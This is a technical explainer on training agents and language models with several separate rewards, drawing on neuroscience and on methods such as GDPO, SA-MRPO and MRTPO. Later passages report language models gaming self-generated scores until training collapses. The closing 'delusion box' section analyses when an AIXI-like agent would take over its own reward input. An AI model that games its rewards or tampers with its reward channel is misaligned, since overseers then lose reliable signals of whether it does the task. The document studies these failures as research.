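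A commenter objected that some systems don't need separate predictions. A planner with a model of the world can simulate the consequences of each option, so it can change its plan as soon as approval stops counting. Psychologists test whether a mouse is planning by changing the reward at the end of a maze. A mouse without a model has to reach the end several times before it changes its route. Byrnes replied that he didn't quite agree, because the term "model-based" covers many different kinds of system.

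I think his position is stronger than the reply suggests, at least for planners that look only a limited distance ahead.

Such a planner needs a value prediction for whatever happens after its last simulated step. If it simulates ten steps and most of the approval arrives later, that prediction still includes the old reward, and separate predictions would let the engineers remove it. Separate predictions would not help a planner that could simulate everything to the end and identify which kind of reward each event earned.

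### Horde and successor features

Byrnes had searched only briefly for earlier work, and commenters pointed him to several systems that already learned many predictions at once. One was Horde, which Sutton and co-workers introduced in 2011. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) explains the idea behind it, the general value function, which predicts the future total of a "pseudo-reward" that the agent need not be trying to maximise. The hospital robot could predict how much light will reach its camera or how much charge its battery will lose. The hypothesis behind this work is that an agent can express its knowledge of the world as many such predictions. Unlike the predictions in Byrnes's design, these don't have to add up to the agent's reward.

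Successor features are closer to what Byrnes wanted. Barreto and colleagues write the reward for a step as a weighted sum of measured features, φ (phi), with weights w:

r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added. For a stored policy j, the successor features ψⱼ(s, a) (psi) are the expected discounted totals of those features after taking action a in state s and following policy j from then on. Because the weights are the same at every step, they can be moved outside the total:

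Qⱼ(s, a) = ψⱼ(s, a) · w

An agent can learn ψⱼ by temporal-difference updates that use the features in place of rewards. In Byrnes's example, the features are approval and task, ψ is (6, 2) for X and (1, 5) for Y, and dropping approval changes w from (1, 1) to (0, 1). Barreto and colleagues use the same equation but store predictions for several policies. Given new weights, their agent scores each action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score under any of them. They call this generalised policy improvement.

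This helps with the chatting robot. Suppose it has also stored a policy that it learned from the task reward alone. That policy makes deliveries on the ward, so its predictions for X are (0, 7). When approval no longer counts, X scores 2 under the old policy and 7 under the stored one, while Y scores 5. The robot now picks X and makes the deliveries.

Barreto and colleagues prove that, if the predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy under the new weights, before any further learning. If the predictions can be wrong by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ). Errors of 0.1 therefore allow a shortfall of 2 when γ = 0.9 and 20 when γ = 0.99. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the guarantee doesn't depend on successor features, which are just an efficient way to evaluate old policies on a new reward.

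Applied to Byrnes's design, which has one policy, the guarantee covers the switch from X to Y. With accurate predictions, the robot does at least as well on the task as it would have done by carrying on as before. It doesn't promise the best policy. A second theorem limits the distance from the best policy, using the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights for which the agent has stored an optimal policy:

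shortfall ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φₘₐₓ × distance + ε)

where φₘₐₓ is the largest size the feature vector can have. For small changes this is informative. With γ = 0.9, φₘₐₓ = 1, exact predictions and a distance of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1. But dropping approval altogether is a distance of 1, which gives a limit of 20. Task returns in this setting can only range from −10 to 10, so the theorem then rules out nothing.

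The guarantee for a new task also assumes that the agent knows the new weights and has features that can express the new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) derives guarantees for rewards that the features cannot express exactly.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated building with four rooms and three classes of object. The agent had to reach a goal while collecting good objects and avoiding bad ones. Every 20,000 steps, the experimenters drew a new value between −1 and 1 for each class, creating 250 tasks in total. Agents with successor features earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. This was a harder test than having an engineer deliberately change the weights, because the agents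 had to learn the new weights from experience.

In another experiment, a simulated robot arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions and also improved on the other 8. The features were the distances to all 12 targets, so the agent had the measurements for the other 8 from the beginning. This is good evidence that agents can reuse known components under new weights, but it doesn't test what happens when the designer forgot a component.

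### One dopamine signal or several

In August 2021, Byrnes added a note to his post saying he had come to believe that the human brain does "more-or-less exactly" what he had proposed. In his account, the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, generates possible thoughts and actions, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deeper in the brain, predict their value. If he is right, the brain should contain several reward prediction errors, one for each kind of reward.

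Neuroscientists have usually described a single prediction error. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes recordings from macaques that Schultz and colleagues published in 1997. Midbrain neurons that release dopamine fired more when the animals received juice unexpectedly. When a visual cue came before the juice, the neurons responded to the cue and no longer to the juice. If the expected juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped. The error in temporal-difference learning behaves the same way, and many later studies have been compatible with this interpretation.

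In *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task* (2024), Hill, Hickman and colleagues trained male rhesus monkeys for several years to bid for juice in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what the juice is worth to them. A monkey's bids for the same amount of juice varied from trial to trial, and its dopamine responses varied with them. The neurons therefore seem to track what a reward is worth to the animal at that moment. But all the rewards were juice, so a neuron that signals total value and one that signals only the value of drink would have responded the same way.

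Other experiments have found dopamine responses that a single reward prediction error doesn't easily explain. The Transmitter describes how Ben Engelhard recorded dopamine neurons in mice during a complex decision task and got confusing results, which Nathaniel Daw, a theorist at Princeton, first advised him to fit to the standard model. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports dopamine signals specific to visual features in the dorsomedial striatum, part of the basal ganglia. *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors* builds on earlier work reporting that dopamine neurons in rats and humans respond when an expected reward is replaced by a different one of equal value.

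These findings don't by themselves support Byrnes. A neuron that responds to a visual feature may be computing the error in predicting one total reward, using only part of the available information. In one model of this kind, the neurons receive different inputs but together train a single value function. For Byrnes's claim to hold, neurons must differ in the kind of reward they respond to.

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, looked for such neurons. Their model is nearly the same as Byrnes's design. It learns a value Vᵢ for each kind of reward and adds them up with weights mᵢ that depend on the animal's current needs:

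V(x) = m₁V₁(x) + m₂V₂(x) + …

Here x is the animal's situation. The weight for food, for example, rises with hunger. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed data from Lak and colleagues, the only published study they knew of that had recorded individual dopamine neurons while cues predicted different types of reward. In the relevant experiment, one monkey saw three cues that predicted 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 ml of juice and two that predicted 0.3 or 1.5 g of banana. Lak and colleagues used the monkey's choices to estimate how much it valued each reward, then showed it one cue at a time and recorded 19 neurons. Millidge and colleagues counted how often each neuron fired between 150 and 500 milliseconds after the cue.

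All 19 neurons responded more strongly to more valuable rewards, which fits the standard account. But in 7 of them, the size of this effect also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. Chance alone would produce about one such neuron, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the reward types produced 7 or more. One neuron that responded to juice fired below its usual rate when the cue predicted 1.5 g of banana, even though this was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Across the neurons, responses to the largest juice reward and the largest banana reward were almost uncorrelated, whereas a shared signal would make them rise and fall together.

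Few neurons responded to only one type of reward, and most seemed to carry a mixture of the juice and banana errors, in proportions that differed between neurons. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network could still learn the correct separate values from such mixtures, even with random connections from the dopamine neurons. *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* had shown that the brain's broad dopamine connections could in principle carry several errors at once. Neither simulation establishes that a real brain uses its dopamine connections this way.

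Nineteen neurons from one monkey are little evidence for a general theory, and Millidge and colleagues call their test preliminary. Juice and banana also differ in taste and texture, so some neurons may have responded to those features. The clearest evidence for separate channels comes from fruit flies, in which different dopamine neurons respond to sugar, water, courtship and unpleasant stimuli. For mammals, *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the newer findings as complicating the single-error picture "without overturning it", which seems about right.

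### Salt, hunger and the speed of change

Behavioural evidence also comes from a rat experiment that Millidge and colleagues simulated. The rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. Researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a condition they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting the salt again, whereas a learner that stored a single value for the lever would have kept avoiding it.

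If the rat predicts salt separately, only the weight on salt has to change. Suppose the rat predicts 4 units of salt from the lever. When it has too much salt in its body, the weight might be −1, which makes the lever worth −4. After depletion, the weight becomes +1 and the lever is worth +4. This explanation requires rats to track salt separately even before they need it. Planning with a model of the world could also explain the result, as the commenter on Byrnes's post would have expected. Millidge and colleagues argue that planning is too complex to be the whole explanation, since animals without a cortex, such as flies, also adapt their behaviour to their needs.

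This works only if the weights are applied when the animal compares options. Millidge and colleagues contrast their model with an earlier one that also learns several values but multiplies each reward by its weight during learning. The earlier model then adds up its values without further weighting, so when needs change, its behaviour doesn't change until it receives the reward again.

Some evidence suggests that need also affects learning. When researchers trained animals that were already full to associate a cue with food, the animals' dopamine neurons later responded to the food and not the cue, as if the animals had learned nothing. Millidge and colleagues therefore added a version of their model in which a low weight also slows learning. An engineer would probably not want to copy this. If giving approval no weight also stopped the robot from learning about it, its predictions of approval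 would be out of date by the time anyone wanted to restore the weight. In Byrnes's design, the predictions keep updating whatever their weight.

Millidge and colleagues also compared their model with the successor representation, the older method that successor features generalise. The successor representation predicts future visits to every state instead of future amounts of each reward, so it can handle any new reward that depends on the state, but it needs more memory. In a 6 × 6 grid with three kinds of object, it stored 36 × 36 = 1,296 numbers, while their model stored 36 × 3 = 108. Both adapted much faster than ordinary temporal-difference learning when a different object became valuable, but still needed some retraining. Millidge and colleagues attributed this to imprecise predictions. Reliance on the old policy may also have contributed, since an agent that has been heading for one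 object has learned what it will collect on those trips.

### Agents with several bodily needs

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, went further and gave each reward its own network. Their simulated animal moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal levels, such as water and sugar, which start at 0.5, fall by 0.004 per step and have a target of 5. Collecting a resource raises the matching level. The animal has to learn within a single life of 30,000 steps.

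The single-value agent has one network and one reward, which is the reduction in its overall need after each step. The modular agent has four networks, each with a reward for one need. It adds their Q-values for each possible move and usually takes the move with the highest total. All the networks receive the same inputs, which are the nearby resources and the four internal levels. The agent can therefore observe how hungry or thirsty it is, but the rewards are only training signals. Each network is a separate Q-learner, so it predicts returns as if the move it rates highest would come next, whereas in Byrnes's design all the predictions describe one shared policy.

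The single-value agent could do the task, but it depended on a well-chosen period of random exploration at the start. With almost no such period, the modular agent matched or outperformed the best single-value agents. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the needs produce exploration by themselves. When thirst determines the next move, the network responsible for food learns about places it would never have chosen.

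Halfway through another test, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-value agent was badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this to modularity, but their reward formula may explain part of it. It defines overall need as

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

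where each d is the distance of a level from its target. If three levels are on target and the remaining one improves from a distance of 2 to a distance of 1, D falls from 4 to 1, which earns a reward of 3. With another level stuck at a distance of 15, the same improvement lowers D by only about 0.03. Read literally, the formula therefore cuts the single-value agent's reward for this improvement by a factor of 90. In the modular agent, the network responsible for that level still receives 3. A fairer comparison would give the single-value agent the sum of the four separate rewards, so that both agents pursued the same total.

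The larger follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), used a variety of environments and again found that modular agents explored without outside prompting and coped better with change. They also kept meeting their needs well as the number of needs grew. But modularity isn't necessary for balancing needs. Dulberg and colleagues' single-value agent reliably reached a range of targets, and *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports a single agent that learned where its resources were and kept its internal state in balance.

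Byrnes worried that separate policies would need several times the resources of one. The modular agent's four independent Q-learners are close to four separate policies, but Dulberg and colleagues gave each a smaller network, with hidden layers of 500 units instead of 1,024. On this small task, at least, learning separately for each need therefore took no more parameters than learning for all of them together, about 1.09 million in either case.

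## Training language models on several rewards

The agents in the last section kept a separate value prediction for each reward. One of the most widely used methods for training language models uses no value predictions, so any separation between rewards has to happen elsewhere in the calculation.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible token a probability. The rewards usually arrive only when the response is complete. For a maths problem, separate programs might check the final answer, layout and length, while a second model trained on human judgements scores safety. All of these rewards are training signals and aren't part of the model's input when it writes.

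### What adding the scores first loses

The method is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the group's average score replaces the value function. With several rewards, engineers commonly add them up for each response and then calculate

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

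where Rᵢ is the total for response i, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the group's totals. Every token in response i gets the same advantage, Aᵢ. The update also limits how far it can push any token's probability at once.

Suppose a response earns 1 for being correct and 1 for being short, and a group has two responses, the first of which is neither. If the second is correct but long, the totals are 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second is both correct and short, the totals are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. The second response therefore gets the same advantage whether it meets one criterion or both.

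*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, proposed normalising each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. When the second response meets both criteria, each reward gives −0.71 and 0.71, and the sums are −1.41 and 1.41. When it meets only one, the other reward is the same for both responses and contributes nothing. The table lists each response's scores as (correct, short).

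| First response | Second response | Advantages if added first | Advantages if normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A final step rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Some of Liu and colleagues' training runs failed without this step.

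In the last row, a correct long response ties with a wrong short one under both methods. Liu and colleagues give a similar case with three responses, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). They write that GDPO would yield non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately. But the second reward is 1 minus the first, so with equal weights the two advantages sum to zero for every response.

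GDPO can break other ties. For example, four responses might score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for correctness and brevity. Adding the rewards before normalising gives the first three responses the same advantage, 0.5. Normalising each reward first gives 0.63 to the correct response and 0.37 to each of the short ones, because correctness was rarer in this group and so had a smaller standard deviation. If short responses had been rarer than correct ones, the short response would have had the higher advantage. GDPO therefore changes the relative weight of the rewards as well as preserving information, and the new weights depend on the group's scores.

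### What GDPO gained

Liu and colleagues first trained two models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to call software tools. One reward scored the format of the call, and the other scored its content from −3 to 3. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy on a standard test with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On average, 80.7% of its calls were in the correct format with GDPO, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. For the larger model, GDPO's gains over GRPO were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct format.

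A simpler fix would be to still add the rewards first but not divide by the standard deviation. Totals of (0, 1) then give −0.5 and 0.5, while (0, 2) gives −1 and 1. Liu and colleagues tried this on the smaller model, and none of its calls had the correct format.

Their maths experiment rewarded correct answers and responses of at most 4,000 tokens. They trained three models and tested each on five sets of problems. GDPO left fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, tied in one and less accurate in four, a weaker result than the paper's claim that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO. The biggest gain in accuracy was on AIME, a difficult American school competition, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training it had scored 29.8%, but 91.5% of its responses were over the limit. GDPO brought that down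 to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, so its main benefit here was that enforcing the length limit reduced accuracy less than it did with GRPO.

Other groups have since used GRPO and GDPO as baselines for their own methods and generally found smaller differences between the two. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that GDPO beat GRPO at writing database queries by 2.0 points with a 3-billion-parameter model and by 0.6 points with a 7-billion-parameter one. On following instructions, GDPO's lead was 0.3 points or less.

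Researchers have nevertheless adopted GDPO quickly. *APE* (2026) uses it to train a system that rewrites prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover GDPO, notes that the advantage enters the update exactly as in GRPO, so each response still ends up with one number.

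### When the easy reward wins

With GDPO, the maths models still learned to satisfy the easier reward first. Under both methods, a model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent this by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and the model's responses became clearly longer only at 0.25.

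Changing the reward so that only correct responses could earn the length reward worked better. A wrong response then scored 0 whatever its length, a correct long one scored 1, and a correct short one scored 2. Under the old rule, a wrong short response and a correct long one both scored 1. On AIME, the change raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, above its 55.4% before training. The share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

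The new rule amounts to multiplying the two scores, so it combines them non-linearly. It avoids the complications of the earlier non-linear examples because each response is a complete episode and is scored only once, at the end, so there are no running totals to track.

In a coding experiment, Liu and colleagues used this conditional length reward with a reward for passing tests, then added a third reward for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed more tests than those trained with GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With three rewards, the pass rates were almost the same, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer errors and their responses exceeded the length limit less often.

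### Less weight for what the model has mastered

Normalising each reward separately, as GDPO does, can even give an easy reward more influence. Suppose that in a group of 16 responses, 8 are correct and 15 are short, and the only long one is correct. The long response gets an advantage of 1 for correctness. Its advantage for length is −3.87, because almost every response passed and the standard deviation is therefore only 0.24. Its total is −2.87, while a wrong short response gets −0.74, so GDPO discourages the correct long response much more strongly than the wrong ones. Adding the scores before normalising would have given the correct long response and the wrong short ones the same advantage, −0.88.

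Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, proposed a correction called SA-MRPO. It normalises each reward as GDPO does (though the standard deviation here divides by the group size, not by one less) and then multiplies it by a weight that shrinks as the model masters it:

weight for reward k = wₖ(1 − sₖ)^κ

Here wₖ is the weight the engineer chose, and sₖ is the average score in the current batch, as a fraction of the possible range. The exponent κ (kappa) sets how strongly mastery affects the weights, and κ = 0 gives GDPO. If the batch averages match the group above, s is 0.5 for correctness and 0.94 for length. With κ = 0.75, the weights are 0.59 and 0.125. The correct long response now gets 0.59 × 1 − 0.125 × 3.87 = 0.11, so training encourages it. Each wrong short response gets −0.56.

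Wang and colleagues compared SA-MRPO with GDPO on maths problems, using two model sizes and either two or three rewards. SA-MRPO was more accurate in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 points. Each result comes from a single training run, and the 5-point gain was on AIME, where one year's set has only 30 problems. SA-MRPO also produced more overlong responses in 10 of the 15 comparisons, though never more than 1.7%. In coding, it passed more tests on three of four benchmarks but had a higher error rate on three.

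Their most informative experiment compared several methods over two or three training runs each, again on maths with rewards for correctness and length:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO | 49.9% | 856 |

SA-MRPO was the only method in the comparison whose trained model beat the original. Part of its advantage over GDPO probably comes from longer responses, since it used about 75% more tokens. SAW, another 2026 method, gives more weight to rewards whose scores vary a lot relative to their average. At the same response length, SA-MRPO scored 2.5 points higher than SAW, only slightly more than the spread between runs. The GRPO figure is not directly comparable because that version had extra reward terms.

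Changing the weights doesn't always help either. When Zhai and colleagues added SAW to GDPO for database queries, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with the smaller model and rose by 0.7 with the larger one.

### Sending each reward to the right tokens

All of these methods give every token in a response the same advantage. If a database query is well laid out but selects the wrong column, the credit for the layout and the penalty for the wrong result both go to every token. Zhai and colleagues propose MRTPO, which moves most of the penalty to the wrong column and most of the credit to the layout.

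It finds the relevant tokens using the information that each reward's checker relies on, such as a description of the required format, the database's error message or the correct query.

1. The model writes its responses as usual, and MRTPO normalises each reward within the group, as in GDPO.
2. The model then processes each finished response again, this time with all the checkers' information in the prompt, and records its predictions for every next token.
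3. It repeats this with one checker's information left out.
4. The more a token's predictions differ between the two passes, the more relevant that token is to the missing checker's reward.

MRTPO spreads half of each reward's advantage evenly across the tokens and the other half in proportion to their relevance to that reward. A token with q times the average relevance gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.5q. If the format advantage is 0.5 and the advantage for the query's result is −1, GDPO gives every token −0.5. Under MRTPO, a layout token with 3 times the average relevance for format and 0.2 times the average for the result gets 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 0.6 = 0.4. The token naming the wrong column, with 0.2 times the average relevance for format and 4 times the average for the result, gets 0.5 × 0.6 − 1 × 2.5 = −2.2. The average over the whole response is still −0.5.

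The model reads information about its rewards in steps 2 and 3, but this information only determines how credit is assigned. On the database and tool tasks, the model does not see it when writing responses, either during training or afterwards.

Zhai and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and averaged over several training runs. On database queries, with three rewards, MRTPO beat GDPO by 1.3 and 1.6 points. On instructions with 5 to 13 constraints, each with its own reward, it gained 1.2 and 0.7 points on average, and 2.4 and 3.2 on a test of constraints the models hadn't trained on. On tool calls, with two rewards, its final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but it learned the format faster. After 10 steps, 97% of its calls were in the right format, compared with 2% of GDPO's.

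They also tested what caused the gain on database queries. With the larger model, GDPO scored 71.6% and MRTPO 73.2%. Shuffling MRTPO's token weights within each response reduced its score to 71.0%, so the gain depends on giving credit to the right tokens. When the model used all the checkers' information together and gave every reward the same token weights, the score was 72.6%. By this measure, finding the relevant tokens accounts for about 1 point of the 1.6-point gain, and finding them separately for each reward adds about 0.6.

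The extra passes make each training step 10% to 20% slower. The method also can't assign a reward such as length to specific tokens, because no particular token determines it, so Zhai and colleagues recommend spreading such rewards evenly across tokens.

### Limits and merged models

Two approaches from 2023 kept objectives apart in other ways. Safe RLHF used separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm to train two scoring models. It then treated harm as something to keep below a limit, not something to trade against helpfulness at a fixed rate. The usual way to train with a limit is to maximise

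helpfulness − λ × harm

and to adjust the multiplier, λ (lambda), during training. It rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it. For a response with an advantage of 1 for helpfulness that is 0.3 more harmful than expected, the combined advantage is 0.4 when λ is 2 and −0.5 once too much harm has pushed λ up to 5.

No fixed scalar reward can in general express this goal, as with the hospital's limit on average noise, but training can aim for it by changing λ. A model can still give a few very harmful responses and stay within the limit if it gives many harmless ones.

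SA-MRPO's weights also change during training, and they rise again if a mastered reward starts to fall. But they enforce no minimum, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that progress on one reward can undo progress on another. Other 2026 methods change how the normalised rewards are combined. Zhai and colleagues describe RVPO, which uses a smooth version of the smallest advantage, much like the rule that scored the hospital robot by the smaller of its two returns. GD²PO drops responses that score above average on some rewards and below average on others.

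The second approach from 2023, rewarded soups, trains a separate copy of a model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters. With one copy trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, each parameter of the merged model is

α × (value in the helpful copy) + (1 − α) × (value in the harmless copy)

An engineer can choose α after training and change it without retraining. The method takes one training run per reward, whereas the Deep Sea Treasure learner needed a new run for every setting of the reward weights. Both copies must start from the same model and stay fairly close to it, since averaging two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Even then, a model with parameters halfway between those of the two copies may not behave like a compromise between them. The method also seems poorly suited to a reward such as one for short text, because a copy trained on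 that reward alone could learn to write almost nothing.

A related method from the same year, Personalized Soups, trained a model for each user preference and merged them at the time of use. Wang and colleagues cite two papers from the summer of 2026 that return to the idea. *Don't mix rewards, mix policies* breaks the problem into several policies, and *SMOPD* trains specialists and combines them by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. (Another way to leave the choice until later is to tell a single model in its prompt what scores to aim for.)

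The methods differ mainly in where several numbers become one:

| Method | Where the rewards become one number |
|---|---|
| GRPO with summed rewards | In each response's total, before comparison with the group |
| GDPO | In each response's advantage, after each reward's comparison with the group |
| SA-MRPO | In the same place as GDPO, with weights that depend on the batch |
| MRTPO | At each token, so one response can contain both positive and negative advantages |
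| Safe RLHF | At each update, with a multiplier that changes during training |
| Rewarded soups | Never during training, since each copy has its own reward; averaging merges parameters instead |

### Do separate rewards prevent cheating?

A model can often raise a flawed score without doing the task better. Adding a second score might prevent this if cheating on one lowers the other.

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) tested two scores that are very easy to exploit because they come from the model itself. One measures how many of the model's responses to a problem reach the same final answer, and the other measures how confident the model is in each token. Neither checks whether the answer is right. They cite 2025 studies that found that training on a single score of this kind often improves a model at first and then ruins it.

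Joarder and colleagues saw the same thing with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When trained on confidence alone, its responses shrank from about 990 tokens to about 100 and became fixed templates. When trained on agreement alone, the model wrote long responses that nearly all ended in the same answer, and its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 71.8% to zero between steps 120 and 140. When trained on both scores, normalised separately as in GDPO, the model kept its accuracy between 65% and 73% until step 200, but accuracy was down to 56.6% at step 240 and 1.1% at step 260.

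The second score therefore delayed the collapse by roughly 120 steps. To keep the model stable until training ended at step 340, Joarder and colleagues also had to penalise large changes to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the model overconfident. Each result comes from one run. They also report that adding the two scores before normalising lowered accuracy, because confidence then had about ten times as much influence on the update as agreement. This is direct evidence that normalising the scores separately helps, at least when their scales are very different.

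In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that can fill in several tokens at once, using one reward for accuracy, which they could check reliably, and another for speed. Normalising the two rewards separately made training more stable. However, when every response in a group is wrong, the accuracy reward is the same for all of them and contributes nothing, so the fastest wrong response gets the most credit. Hu and colleagues therefore dropped prompts that had no correct response or little difference in speed. They also added a training term that made the tokens of correct responses more likely. Training eventually collapsed without the filter, and accuracy gradually fell without the extra term.

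Wang and colleagues also tested faulty scores by setting the length reward to zero for a fixed 30% of possible responses, whatever their length. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points with GDPO and by 2.1 or 2.7 with SA-MRPO, depending on κ. It fell by 10.2 points with DVAO, which favours rewards that vary more within a group. That is about as much as the model had gained from training. Each result comes from a single run. All the methods normalised each reward separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether doing so helps. The errors were also effectively random, so the experiment tests the effect of noise more than of cheating.

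A second score can reveal only the cheating it measures. A model that gives the same confident wrong answer every time scores well on both agreement and confidence, however carefully an engineer normalises them. Assigning credit more precisely could even make a bad score more harmful, and Zhai and colleagues warn that training more efficiently on checkable rewards also makes it easier to optimise badly specified ones.

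## Agents that perceive their reward: AIXI and the designs that answer it

A language model trained in these ways doesn't see its scores while it writes. Theorists who study ideal agents often assume instead that the agent perceives its reward along with everything else and plans how to get more of it. The standard example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in a series of papers and a 2005 book. No computer can run AIXI in full, because it has to consider every program that might describe the world. But its definition is exact, so researchers can work out how it would behave. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper limit of intelligence, measured as average reward across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

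### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI acts for a fixed number of cycles, m. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ and then receives an observation oₖ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₖ, which is one number. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls this pair a percept. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes a simplified version of the whole agent in one line:

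aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The round brackets after argmax, max and Σ give what each operation ranges over. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

1. Each q is a computer program that might describe the world. The last sum includes only programs that would output exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ if they received the actions a₁ to aₘ. Some of those percepts have already happened, so one wrong prediction eliminates a program for good.
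2. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves its weight, so AIXI considers simple worlds more likely.
3. The square brackets contain the total reward from the current cycle to the last one, without discounting.
4. The Σ and max signs alternate because AIXI can choose its actions but not its percepts. It averages over the percepts that might come next and assumes that it will then pick the best action.
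5. Argmax returns the action with the highest result.

Suppose AIXI controls the hospital robot, has one cycle left, and can rule out all but two programs, which are 10 and 12 bits long. The shorter one has four times the weight, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for the shortcut and 0 for the main corridor. The longer one predicts 0 for the shortcut and 3 for the corridor. The shortcut has an expected reward of 0.8 and the corridor 0.6, so the robot takes the shortcut.

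AIXI has no parameters for a training signal to adjust. It keeps its entire history and uses past rewards as evidence about which program is running. That evidence helps it predict future rewards, but not decide whether they are worth pursuing. If the hospital cares about both speed and safety, someone has to combine the two scores before they enter the percept.

Programmers have built approximations of AIXI. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

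### The delusion box

An agent that maximises an input can gain by taking control of that input. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalised the problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They put a "delusion box" between the world and the agent's senses. The box at first passes every input through unchanged, but with each action the agent can also send it a program that rewrites the next input.

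Ring and Orseau considered four agents that plan like AIXI but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its input | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to display those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Yes, to produce a sequence it can predict perfectly |
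| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out, weighted by their prior probability | Not consistently, because its own program's output teaches it little |

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box exists before it tries to use it. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing and r̄ its average reward without using it. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than P per step. Leaving it alone gives less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), an upper bound that assumes the maximum reward of 1 on every step if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). That threshold is 67% if r̄ is 0.5 and 91% if r̄ is 0.9.

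The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because its score halves with every step of delay. If one observation is enough to show the goal and reaching it honestly takes ten actions, the threshold is 2^(1 − 10), or about 0.2%.

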